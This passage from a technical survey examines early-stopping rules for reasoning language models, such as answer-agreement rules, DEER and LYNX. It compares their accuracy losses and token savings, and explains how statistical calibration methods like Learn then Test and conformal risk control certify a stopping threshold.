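The researchers also ran Dynasor's single-trace rule as its developers released it. By default, it stops after three matching answers. With DeepSeek 7B, it saved 77% of tokens but lost 56 points of accuracy, and with Qwen3-8B it saved 90% but lost 70 points. The strictest released setting, which requires eight matches, still lost 31.6 points on average. Fu and colleagues had tested the same DeepSeek model on the same three benchmarks, so harder problems don't explain why their results were different. More likely, the default stops much sooner than the settings that produced their published savings.

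Other groups also found large losses in accuracy. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Liu and Wang's rule cut Qwen3-30B's average accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. Dynasor kept accuracy at 79.7% but saved only 3% of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested newer models on mathematics and science, with each method at its default settings.

| Model | Full reasoning | Dynasor | Liu and Wang's rule | DEER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
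| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% | 70.9% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 59.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 51.9% | 65.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 56.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% |

Stopping when answers agreed lost few points on Gemma but many on the Qwen models. DEER also lost 5 to 12 points on the first three models, so passing the gates at a well-chosen threshold doesn't make DEER safe at its default threshold.

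### A stable answer is not a finished one

Mo and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between a stable answer and finished reasoning. A model asked for a trial answer has to give one, even if it has not worked anything out. Its trial answers can therefore match while most of the reasoning is still to be done.

In 1,477 of 1,500 traces by DeepSeek 7B on MATH-500, three trial answers in a row agreed without any hesitation. The first time this happened in a trace, the agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time. The same traces were right 90.7% of the time when they ran to the end. Across all 18 combinations, with hesitant answers allowed to count, half of the first agreements came within the first tenth of the trace. Those early agreed answers were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the traces ran to the end. Later first agreements were more reliable, and the few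 that came 40% to 60% of the way through a trace were right 77% of the time.

The researchers say that agreement does track correctness once a trace is over, but their evidence is mixed. When every trial answer in a trace agreed, the answer was right 97.8% of the time, though only 186 of the 1,500 traces were like that. When just the last five agreed, the figure was 90.4%, about the same as for full traces in general, so agreement at the end gave an operator almost no extra information about whether the answer was right.

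In another experiment, the researchers took the same unfinished trace and asked for the answer in two ways, once with their own short request and once with Dynasor's sentence. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. A model that had settled on a wrong answer should give that answer to both requests, so many early trial answers must be produced by the request itself. The two wordings differed in accuracy by less than one point, so neither was simply worse.

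Two people also labelled all 134 wrong stops from an exploratory run with DeepSeek 7B on MATH-500. In 24.6%, the model had settled on a wrong answer. In 56.7%, it had not settled on any answer, and its trial answer was a guess or an intermediate quantity. The other 18.7% were format errors. On one problem, which asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, the model answered "D" at every check from token 384 to token 1,600, although the question has no lettered options. The 134 stops came from a rule with a short window, which probably inflates the share of unsettled answers.

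Some models keep reasoning after a forced stop. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model later wrote a second end-of-thinking marker, usually after more reasoning in what should have been its answer. With Dynasor, this happened in 28.4% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 22.8% from QwQ-32B, but in under 3% from two other models. It never happened in the naturally ended traces they examined. DEER also caused it in 33.9% of QwQ-32B's responses, so stopping on confidence can interrupt unfinished reasoning too.

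### Asking for more agreement

The obvious remedy is to require more matching answers before stopping. Mo and colleagues tested this on all 3,420 traces from the two main models, checking every 128 tokens and never stopping before token 512. In the table, the share of stops on abandoned answers covers only traces that finished within their token limit. The last two columns include every trace, with those that ran out of tokens counted as wrong.

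| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the trace later abandoned | Net saving | Right answers lost | Right answers rescued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% | 1,751 | 41 |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% | 879 | 47 |
| 8 | 13.7% | 43.6% | 269 | 54 |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% | 155 | 57 |
| 16 | 9.0% | 23.5% | 100 | 52 |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% | 42 | 40 |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% | 30 | 39 |

When reasoning was stopped after 12 matching answers, 216 stops returned an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of these, the model would have corrected a wrong answer, which gives a lost-correct risk of 4.5%. In 45, it would have replaced one wrong answer with another. In the remaining 16, stopping rescued a right answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one. The other 41 rescues in the table came from traces that would have run out of tokens.

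Requiring more than 24 matches did not further reduce the share of abandoned answers, but the saving continued to shrink. Some wrong answers last a long time. On one MATH-500 problem, DeepSeek 7B gave the trial answer 37 ten times in a row, at checks 64 tokens apart, before its reasoning reached the right answer, 46. A rule requiring three matches stops at token 256 and returns 37, and a rule requiring eight stops later but also returns 37. A rule requiring twelve does not stop during this run, so the model has time to correct itself.

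No window is long enough for every trace. On a trigonometry problem whose answer is −24/25, the same model answered 0 at the first check and repeated it 27 times, through token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. A rule requiring 24 matches would have stopped the model on this wrong answer, although it reached the right one by the end of the trace.

### Why ten matches are not ten votes

If the ten answers that gave 37 were independent votes, each multiplying the odds by 1.5 as in the earlier example, the odds that 37 is right would be 58 to 1, or about 98%.

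But trial answers from one trace share nearly all their evidence. A check at token 704 uses the same text as the check at token 640, plus 64 new tokens, so 91% of its text is unchanged.

Checking more often therefore produces more matches without producing more evidence. Ten matches span 576 tokens of reasoning when checks are 64 tokens apart, and 4,608 when they are 512 apart. But wider spacing alone isn't enough to make a rule safe. Among rules that checked every 512 tokens, the smallest accuracy loss was 1.6 points, and the rule that achieved it saved only 1.7% of tokens.

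This account of dependence is an argument based on how trial answers work. Mo and colleagues did not experimentally vary the dependence between answers to measure its effect on accuracy.

### What DEER does differently

DEER uses a different signal from the agreement rules and also checks at different points, taking trial answers at words such as "Wait". To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers tried each signal at each set of checkpoints on the 659 development traces where DEER had at least one checkpoint.

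| Signal | Checkpoints | Largest saving with at most one point lost | Gates passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | those of the agreement rules | 0.2% | none |
| Agreement | DEER's | 3.9% | none |
| Confidence | those of the agreement rules | 13.9% | none |
| Confidence | DEER's | 28.3% | all three |

Better checkpoints helped both signals save tokens, but they didn't make agreement accurate. At DEER's checkpoints, any agreement rule that saved 20% of tokens lost at least 10.2 points of accuracy. Confidence at the other checkpoints met the conservative gate's limits on accuracy and total saving, but narrowly missed the gate because it saved tokens in only 14 of the 18 combinations (78%) and the gate required 80%.

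### How much the empty gates prove

On the training split, 478 agreement rules passed the conservative gate. Of those, 364 also passed on the test split, but none passed on the development split. A study that reported results on only the training split, or only the test split, could have called hundreds of rules safe. With 3,520 rules to choose from, some will also look good on any one set of problems by luck.

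The same figures weaken the negative result. These rules did unusually badly on the development split, with a median loss of 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 points on the test split. The development split is also small, with only six AIME problems and eight AMC problems per seed. Because every combination has equal weight, losing a single AIME answer in one combination lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, nearly all the loss that the conservative gate allows.

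The results also depend on how problems are weighted. When the researchers counted every development problem equally, still no rule passed, but the best rule within one point of full accuracy saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. The window counts above, which pool all three splits, are more favorable still. Requiring 24 matches lost 42 right answers and gained 40, a net loss of less than 0.1 points, and saved 12.9%. This meets the conservative gate's limits on accuracy and total saving. By the same calculation, requiring 16 matches would meet those two limits for the balanced gate, and requiring 12 would meet them for the token-efficient gate.

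MATH-500 supplies 88% of those traces, so the pooled figures mostly reflect its problems. Weighting the benchmarks equally gives two thirds of the weight to the harder AMC and AIME problems, where agreement rules appear to lose more. An operator whose traffic resembles MATH-500 might find an acceptable agreement rule, but the average would not show how that rule performs on harder questions.

The comparison with DEER uses more data. On the training and development splits together, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points of accuracy at a saving of 28%, while DEER lost 0.5. DEER also passed on two models held out of the main test, gaining 0.2 points on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and losing 0.7 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. No agreement rule passed the conservative gate on either model, although a few passed the looser gates on the Qwen model, whose trial answers settled somewhat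 earlier.

All the problems were competition mathematics with answers that software can check, and all the models were open, with at most 32 billion parameters. The 3,520 rules also relied on a single wording of the request. Mo and colleagues suggest requiring the model to give the same answer to two differently worded requests, which would be hard to meet early in a trace and easy near the end, but they haven't tested this.

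The test covers agreement only as the sole reason to stop. Agreement can still be useful as one check among several, as in PUMA, which looks for it only after the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. In the PUMA paper, removing the requirement that trial answers match lowered average accuracy with DeepSeek 7B by 2.9 points.

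## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

An operator who picks a confidence threshold by trying values on past questions may choose one that did well only by luck, as can happen with agreement rules. Statisticians have worked out how large a margin to leave for this. Their methods don't need the confidence score to be calibrated, or even to be a probability. With a poor score, the operator saves fewer tokens, but the bound on errors still holds as long as future questions are exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold.

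### Testing each threshold

The operator collects a calibration set of questions with known answers, none of them used to train the score. The operator also decides what counts as a loss. For lost-correct risk, the loss on a question is 1 for a premature stop and 0 otherwise. The operator then generates a full trace for every question and works out where each candidate threshold would have stopped it. The average loss at a threshold estimates its risk.

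Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the tolerated level $\alpha$. If $k$ of the $n$ questions had a loss of 1, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few losses when the risk is exactly $\alpha$:

$$p = \Pr(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le k)$$

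A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. Suppose an operator has 200 calibration questions, tolerates a 5% risk, and accepts a 5% chance ($\delta$) of certifying an unsafe threshold.

| Threshold | Losses in 200 questions | Observed risk | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0004 |
| 0.97 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 3.5% | 0.21 |

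The threshold of 0.90 fails even though its observed risk is below 5%, because a threshold with a true risk of 5% would have an observed risk at least that low about one time in five.

Testing more thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.0125, so only 0.99 and 0.97 pass. Fixed-sequence testing is less strict. The operator decides on an order before looking at the calibration data, usually from the strictest threshold down, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The operator can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In this example, the operator also certifies 0.95.

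With probability at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set, all the certified thresholds simultaneously have a risk of at most 5%. The operator can therefore deploy the one that uses the fewest tokens, even if the token counts come from the same calibration questions. If no threshold passes, the operator has no certified way to stop early.

### How many questions it takes

The least data an operator can need is the amount that would suffice if no calibration question had a loss. The p-value is then $(1-\alpha)^n$, which must be at most $\delta$, so

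$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, this gives 58.4, rounded up to 59 questions, for a 5% risk and about 3,000 for a 0.1% risk. Each loss raises the number of questions needed.

| Losses in the calibration set | Questions needed to certify 5% | Questions needed to certify 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,300 |

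These numbers apply to a single threshold, or to the first one in a fixed sequence. An operator who tests 100 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction needs at least 149 questions for the 5% risk.

Common benchmarks are too small to certify strict risk targets. Even with no losses, the lowest risk that can be certified is 9.5% using the 30 problems from one year's AIME, 1.5% using the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest part, and 0.6% using MATH-500.

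### Upper confidence bounds and conformal risk control

Instead of a p-value, the operator can compute an upper confidence bound, a number that the risk is unlikely to exceed. *Conformal Thinking* uses the simplest version, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For any one threshold, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{risk} \le \text{observed risk} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

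This method works for any loss between 0 and 1, including fractions, but the margin is wide when losses are rare. Even with no observed losses, an operator needs 600 questions to certify a 5% risk, ten times as many as with the binomial calculation.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) selects the lowest threshold for which the bound is below $\alpha$ at that threshold and every stricter one. It gives the same guarantee as Learn then Test, but the proof requires the risk to be monotone, meaning here that a stricter threshold never has a higher risk. With this assumption, the operator doesn't need to correct for testing many thresholds. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) gives bounds that hold at all thresholds in a range at once, so operators can see how the risk changes before deciding how much to tolerate.

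Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs less data. If no loss can exceed $B$, the operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\text{observed risk} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra term has the same effect as adding one more question with the worst possible loss. With $B = 1$ and no observed losses, 19 questions are enough for a 5% risk limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit.

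The two guarantees differ in what the 5% refers to. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over both the new question and the calibration set. Some calibration sets will give a threshold with a higher risk, and others will offset this with a lower one. For instance, a threshold with a true risk of 10% has no losses on 19 calibration questions 13.5% of the time, but on 59 questions only 0.2% of the time. An operator who calibrates once and then serves millions of questions relies on a single calibration set, so the stronger guarantee is more useful.

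Conformal risk control also requires the loss on each individual question to be monotone, and a stopping rule can break this condition. Suppose a trace holds the right answer when the score reaches 0.90, a wrong one at 0.95, and the right one again at 0.99. The losses at these thresholds are 0, 1 and 0, so raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 makes the final answer wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when losses are non-monotone, the true risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum loss, whatever the target risk.

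*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The losses in the example become 1, 1 and 0. The guarantee then holds, but the operator has to treat a harmless stop at 0.90 as a loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives the guarantee from the stability of the selection procedure, which is roughly how little one more question affects the result. It also shows that monotone losses are one way to get stability. Learn then Test avoids the problem because it doesn't require monotonicity.

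### Conformal Thinking and its two thresholds

Wang and colleagues apply upper confidence bounds to reasoning traces in *Conformal Thinking*. They use the usual upper threshold, $\lambda_+$, which ends the reasoning when the confidence score is high enough. They also add a lower threshold, which ends the reasoning when the model is making too little progress, so that the operator can pass the question to a person or another system.

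A fixed lower threshold would stop nearly every trace at the start, when confidence is low, so theirs rises as the model uses up tokens. In its simplest form, after $\omega$ tokens of a total budget of $B$, the threshold is

$$\lambda_-(\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(\omega - B/2)}}$$

where $c$ controls how steeply it rises. With a budget of 10,000 tokens and $c = 0.001$, the threshold is 0.05 after 2,000 tokens, 0.5 after 5,000 and 0.95 after 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.4 continues past the first of these points but stops at about 4,600 tokens.

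Each threshold has its own loss. For a trace of at most $T$ steps that stops at step $t$ with score $s_t$, the losses are

$$\ell_+ = \mathbf{1}[s_t \ge \lambda_+]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } t \text{ is wrong}]$$

$$\ell_- = \frac{\mathbf{1}[s_t \le \lambda_-]}{T-t+1} \sum_{k=t}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ is right}]$$

The upper loss is 1 when a confident stop returns a wrong answer, whether or not the model would have corrected it with more reasoning. This includes every premature stop at the upper threshold, so limiting the upper risk to 5% also limits the lost-correct risk from those stops to 5%.

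The lower loss is the share of the remaining steps at which the trial answer would have been right. Wang and colleagues chose an average so that one lucky guess among many later steps would add little to the loss. But the average also gives little weight to questions that the model solves late. If a trace stops at step 3 of 10 and would have held the right answer at steps 9 and 10, the loss is 2/8 = 0.25, even though the full trace would have ended with the right answer. If every abandoned question were like this one, a 5% bound would allow the model to give up on 20% of all questions, even though it would have solved them with the full trace.

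The operator deploys whichever passing threshold wastes the fewest steps. For the upper threshold, the waste is the number of steps between the first right answer and the stop, divided by $T$. The operator can also compare several confidence scores this way and use the most efficient one.

The lower threshold is most useful when many questions are too hard for the model. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions in different proportions. The upper threshold provided most of the token savings when solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones three to one. When at least half were unsolvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold, and adding the lower one saved tokens at similar accuracy.

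### Forty splits with fifty questions each

To test the guarantee, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. They made 40 random splits, each with 50 problems for setting the threshold and the rest for testing it. They varied the target risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They used four signals: the confidence of a trial answer, the entropy signal from EAT, a hidden-state classifier, and the number of tokens so far.

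Without the margin, the average test risk over the 40 splits stayed within the target, but the band of one standard deviation around it often crossed the target, so many individual splits exceeded it. The violations were worst for the lower threshold, whose shape can fit the quirks of the 50 problems more closely. With the margin, the test risk consistently stayed below the target. In a further test that set the threshold on only 8, 16 or 40 problems, the margin mattered more with fewer problems.

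Wang and colleagues don't report the $\delta$ they used, but with $\delta = 0.05$ and 50 problems, the margin is 17 percentage points. No threshold could then pass for a risk target below 17%, even with no losses. The experiment shows that the margin prevents violations, but 50 problems are far too few to certify the low risks that most operators would want.

The hidden-state classifier was the most efficient signal for this model, but Wang and colleagues trained it on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, nearly the same collection they tested it on. It may be less efficient on new problems.

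### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues assume that both risks are monotone. They acknowledge that a rigorous check of this requires large samples, and the margin matters least when samples are large. The assumption is plausible for the upper threshold, since fewer traces reach a stricter threshold. However, a trace that takes longer to reach the stricter threshold may have changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

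Their algorithm also checks each threshold separately, without requiring all stricter ones to pass, and it chooses among several signals. The Hoeffding bound holds only for one threshold of one signal, both fixed in advance. Even if monotonicity removes the need to correct for the number of thresholds, choosing among four signals requires dividing $\delta$ by four, which raises the margin from 17 to 21 points. A full correction for 100 thresholds per signal would raise it to 30. Wang and colleagues mention this correction but did not use it in their experiments.

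They set the two thresholds in turn, first $\lambda_+$ and then $c$ with $\lambda_+$ fixed. Testing all pairs with Learn then Test would be more rigorous, but they report that the two-step method worked as well in practice. With the two-step method, though, the lower threshold can undo the upper one's guarantee. Suppose the upper threshold alone returns 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. If the lower threshold then removes 2 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, 8 of the remaining 53 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 15%.

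Wang and colleagues expect this to happen only under extreme changes in the questions. It also involves a different quantity from the loss $\ell_+$ above. The lower threshold can raise the error rate among the answers that users receive, but it can only reduce confident wrong answers as a share of all questions.

### Four methods that bound different events

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, limit how often stopping early changes the final answer. They don't guarantee correctness because the model can't answer some questions however long it reasons, so even a rule that never stops early may miss a target for correct answers. Letting the model finish always meets a target for unchanged answers, and calibrating to that target requires no answer key.

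A bound on changed answers also bounds lost-correct risk, because a premature stop always changes the answer. It is stricter than necessary, since it also counts rescues and changes from one wrong answer to another.

Wu and colleagues calibrate a less direct loss. A hidden-state classifier gives a probability $f$ that the current answer matches the final one. The loss is $1-f$ if they match and $f$ if they don't, so it measures the classifier's error. If $f = 0.9$ at every stop and 90% of answers match, the average loss is 0.18, although only 10% of answers changed. In cases like this, the loss overstates the harm, which is safe. But Wu and colleagues use the plain binomial p-value, which is exact only for losses of 0 or 1. For fractional losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply the binomial probability by $e$, about 2.7.

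In one of their traces, a DeepSeek model reached the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, and the classifier gave it a probability of 0.72. The probability fell to 0.48 when the model went back to check, then rose to 0.99 when it reached 63 again at step 41. In a test on only 50 held-out questions from the collection they used for calibration, the method cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. On AIME, GPQA and MATH-500, it cut them by up to 20%.

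In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) try to limit how often a model stops reasoning too early. They force trial answers at words such as "wait", as DEER does, and train a hidden-state classifier on the results. The operator chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and the researchers claim to guarantee that exits will be right at least that often.

The formula in the paper doesn't give this guarantee. It sets the threshold using only checkpoints where the trial answer was right, so that the rule exits at 95% of them. This limits how many good exits the rule misses, but not how many bad exits it makes. Suppose there are 1,000 checkpoints with right answers and 1,000 with wrong ones. The rule exits at 950 of the right ones. If 400 of the wrong ones also meet the threshold, about 30% of exits are wrong.

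A worked example in the paper uses a different rule, under which the model exits only when calibration rules out the label "continue thinking". Such a rule can limit how often a wrong trial answer triggers an exit. It also fits the experiments, where a higher confidence level led to fewer exits, whereas the formula would produce more. The table shows the results for QwQ-32B.

| Confidence level | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens saved | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens saved |
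| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning | 91.0% | – | 70.0% | – |
| 97% | 91.4% | 14.4% | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 22.4% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| 90% | 89.0% | 28.6% | 63.3% | 23.8% |
| 80% | 87.0% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 70% | 79.8% | 50.1% | 46.7% | 40.7% |

Adjusting the confidence level trades accuracy against tokens, but these figures don't show how often exits were wrong. Akgül and colleagues calibrated the threshold on one collection of competition problems and reused it elsewhere, where the guarantee doesn't formally apply.

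*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a number missing. Models often reason at length about these and then answer anyway. When this rule stops the reasoning, the system can ask for clarification or decline to answer. The rule limits the probability of stopping on a well-posed question.

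Every 250 tokens, the software counts phrases that express missing information, using a list of 102 keywords, and divides the count by the number of tokens so far. For each well-posed calibration question, the operator records the highest value the trace reaches. With 199 such questions and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 190th smallest of these maxima. If a new well-posed question is exchangeable with the others, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This limit holds regardless of the number of checks, because the maximum covers all of them.

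Xie and colleagues calibrated the rule on school mathematics problems and tested it with 12 models on four other problem sets. It halted reasoning on 2.6% to 5.5% of well-posed questions and 49% to 75% of ill-posed ones. When they used DEER's confidence score in the same procedure, it halted 17% and 20% of well-posed questions on the two sets that differed most from the calibration problems. They also tested a rule based on the time between keywords, which halted fewer well-posed questions. Its error limit is only approximate because it depends on the gaps between keywords being independent.

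| Method | Event the method is meant to bound | What calibration requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal Thinking, upper threshold | a confident stop returns a wrong answer | right answers |
| Conformal Thinking, lower threshold | the rule gives up although later steps hold the right answer | right answers |
| Thought Calibration | the answer at the stop differs from the final one | full traces |
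| LYNX | an exit at a checkpoint where the trial answer is wrong | right answers |
| Statistical Early Stopping | a halt on a well-posed question | well-posed questions |

A 5% limit therefore means something different in each row. If a model confidently gives the same wrong answer from start to finish, stopping it early counts as an error under LYNX and under Conformal Thinking's upper threshold, but not under Thought Calibration.

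### A 5% risk with half the stops wrong

Most of these bounds are marginal guarantees, which average over all questions, including those where the rule never stops. Suppose a rule stops early on 100 of 1,000 questions and returns a wrong answer on 50 of those 100. Its risk is 50/1,000 = 5%, so it meets a 5% target even though half of its early answers are wrong.

A rule that rarely stops reasoning early can therefore pass easily. The strictest thresholds lead to few losses mainly because few traces reach them, whether or not the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

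An operator who wants early answers to be reliable can certify the error rate among stops instead. Learn then Test allows this and works through the example of selective classification, where a model answers only some questions and the error rate covers just those. But only the questions on which the rule stops provide evidence. To certify a 5% error rate among stops, the operator needs at least 59 stops without an error. If the rule stops on a tenth of questions, getting 59 stops takes about 590 calibration questions. Certifying the error rate on a rare type of question also takes a larger calibration set, since the set may contain almost no examples of that type.

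### When the data choose the stopping point

Like calibration, a guarantee that holds at each checkpoint doesn't carry over to the checkpoint where a rule stops. Habib and Shihab (2026) show how large the gap can be in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*. They study early-exit networks, which can return a result after any of several layers, rather than reasoning traces. At each exit, the network produces a set of possible answers, calibrated to include the right one with probability $1-\alpha$. The system stops at the first exit where the set contains a single answer.

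Suppose the right answer is always 1, there are ten exits, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The first exit returns only the answer 0 on 5% of inputs and the set {0, 1} on the rest. The second does the same on a different 5%, and so on. Each exit misses the right answer 5% of the time. But the system stops as soon as an exit returns just one answer, which is always the wrong one here, so it fails on 10 × 5% = 50% of inputs. With $L$ exits, the error can reach $L\alpha$.

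LYNX has this weakness because it calibrates individual checkpoints, and a limit for each checkpoint doesn't guarantee the same limit for a whole question. One of its traces passed 23 checkpoints before exiting at the 24th.

Habib and Shihab calibrate the whole path at once. At each exit, each candidate answer gets a score for how poorly it fits. The software tracks each candidate's highest score so far and removes the candidate once that score exceeds a single threshold. A removed candidate never returns, so the set of candidates remaining at any exit contains the set remaining at the last one. The operator sets the threshold so that the last set includes the right answer with probability $1-\alpha$. The set at any earlier exit then includes it too, however the system decides when to stop, provided that it doesn't use the right answer to decide. The operator can change the stopping rule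 later without recalibrating. Xie and colleagues use the maximum over a trace for the same purpose.

Four language tasks were each tested with two small models. The target was for the returned set to include the right answer 90% of the time. Calibrating each exit separately achieved only 81.4%. Calibrating the path achieved 90.1% and took 71% as long as a full pass. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of exits also met the target, at 95.4%, but took 79% as long as a full pass and returned larger sets.

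Habib and Shihab state that their guarantee doesn't ensure that an early result agrees with the full network's result, or that coverage holds for every type of input or under arbitrary changes in the inputs. It also applies to a set that may contain several answers. When they applied the method to a language model's next-word predictions, the sets contained 7,162 to 9,620 tokens on average, and at most 0.52% of cases stopped early. Even a useful guarantee for each token would not show that a complete answer is right.

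Learn then Test is a more direct solution for a reasoning trace with one final answer, because it tests the complete stopping rule. Each question contributes one loss, no matter how many checkpoints there are or how closely they depend on each other, so the 59-question calculation applies to the whole rule.

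## New workloads and rare, hard questions

A certified limit on lost-correct risk can fail when the traffic changes. Even on unchanged traffic, the limit can hold overall while early stopping loses many correct answers in a small group of questions. Dong, Qin and Shah measured the effect of a change in traffic in their serving study, which also compared learned stopping rules with static budgets.

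### Learned rules against a plain token limit

Dong and colleagues ran four open models on five benchmarks, in 15 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they certified static budgets and a learned stopping rule to the same 5% limit on lost-correct risk, then kept the passing policy of each kind that used the least compute. They repeated this on 50 random splits of the questions into a calibration half and a test half.

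The learned rule takes trial answers at up to 14 checkpoints. At each one, a small classifier combines eight measurements, including the number of tokens so far, the confidence of the trial answer and how often the model has repeated it. The classifier predicts whether stopping would give a wrong answer where the full trace would have given a correct one. Stopping on a wrong trial answer therefore counts as safe if the full trace also ends in a wrong answer.

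The table shows the share of tokens saved after subtracting those spent on trial answers, with the static budget first and the learned rule second. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice math word problems, and DeepSeek 8B is a model built on Llama.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 34.1%, 45.7% | 33.6%, 50.6% | 16.5%, 8.2% | 1.3%, 0.0% |
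| MATH-500 | 13.7%, 25.2% | 18.3%, 28.7% | 22.9%, 18.8% | 21.2%, 14.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1%, 26.0% | 33.4%, 19.2% | 24.2%, 19.8% | 30.2%, 23.9% |
| AQuA | 18.7%, 29.1% | – | – | – |
| GPQA | 4.0%, 11.0% | 4.7%, 19.2% | – | – |

Static budgets saved 20.5% on average and learned rules saved 22.7%. The learned rule saved more in seven combinations and the static budget in eight. The learned rule's clearest advantage was with the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, where it saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more, with accuracy 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning.

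On MMLU-Pro, the static budget benefited from cutting long traces on questions the model gets wrong anyway. On GPQA, a single budget has to be long because the model reaches some right answers very late. Among the questions Qwen3-8B eventually answered correctly, the trial answer became right and stayed right after a median of about 1,500 tokens, but for one in ten this took about 7,500 or more.

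Rules that use a single signal did worse. Dong and colleagues certified four of them together, including versions of the signals behind DEER and the agreement rules, and they saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A single signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, so the rule needs a very strict threshold to meet a 5% target, and it then seldom stops reasoning early.

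Many of the differences between learned rules and static budgets are small enough to change sign. When Dong and colleagues sampled new traces for MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, the learned rule went from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead. In eight combinations, the better policy also changed at least once as the tolerated risk rose from 5% to 20%. The table's results are based on trial answers reusing the computation already done on the trace. If the operator instead pays to resend the trace at a quarter of the output price, the static budget beats the 14-checkpoint rule everywhere.

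An operator can certify both kinds of policy on the calibration set and deploy the one that saves more, which avoids guessing between them. This saved 23.7% on average. It did badly only on GPQA with Qwen3-32B, where it saved 7.6%, compared with 19.2% for the learned rule alone. The calibration set there had 99 questions, and splitting the permitted error between the two kinds of policy left little room for any loss.

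On a server running Qwen3-8B, mean response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated. The static budget shortened the slowest requests more than the learned rule did. On MMLU-Pro, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 with the learned rule and 48 with the static budget.

### Moving a policy to another task

Dong and colleagues then ran each certified policy, unchanged, on the other benchmarks with the same model. This gave 44 pairs of a calibration task and a new task. The static budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% target in 18 pairs, though not always the same ones. The table lists every combination of calibration task and new task in which at least one policy failed, with the range of lost-correct risk across the models tested.

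| Calibrated on | Moved to | Static budget | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | MATH-500 | 22.6–50.8% | 0–45.0% |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 13.0–32.8% | 0–17.4% |
| GSM8K | GPQA | 26.3–27.0% | 26.3–27.4% |
| GSM8K | AQuA | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPQA | 9.8–11.8% | 5.1–5.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 3.0–8.1% | 2.7–8.2% |
| AQuA | GPQA | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| AQuA | MATH-500 | 5.5% | 9.3% |
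| MATH-500 | GPQA | 4.0–4.1% | 4.2–7.0% |
| GPQA | MATH-500 | 0.4–0.6% | 2.2–5.8% |

GSM8K was the calibration task in 11 of the static budget's failures and 9 of the learned rule's. The zeros in the table come from DeepSeek 8B, whose learned rule never stopped early after calibration on GSM8K and so had no losses from early stopping on other tasks. The failures after calibration on other tasks were much milder, at 5.1% to 11.8%.

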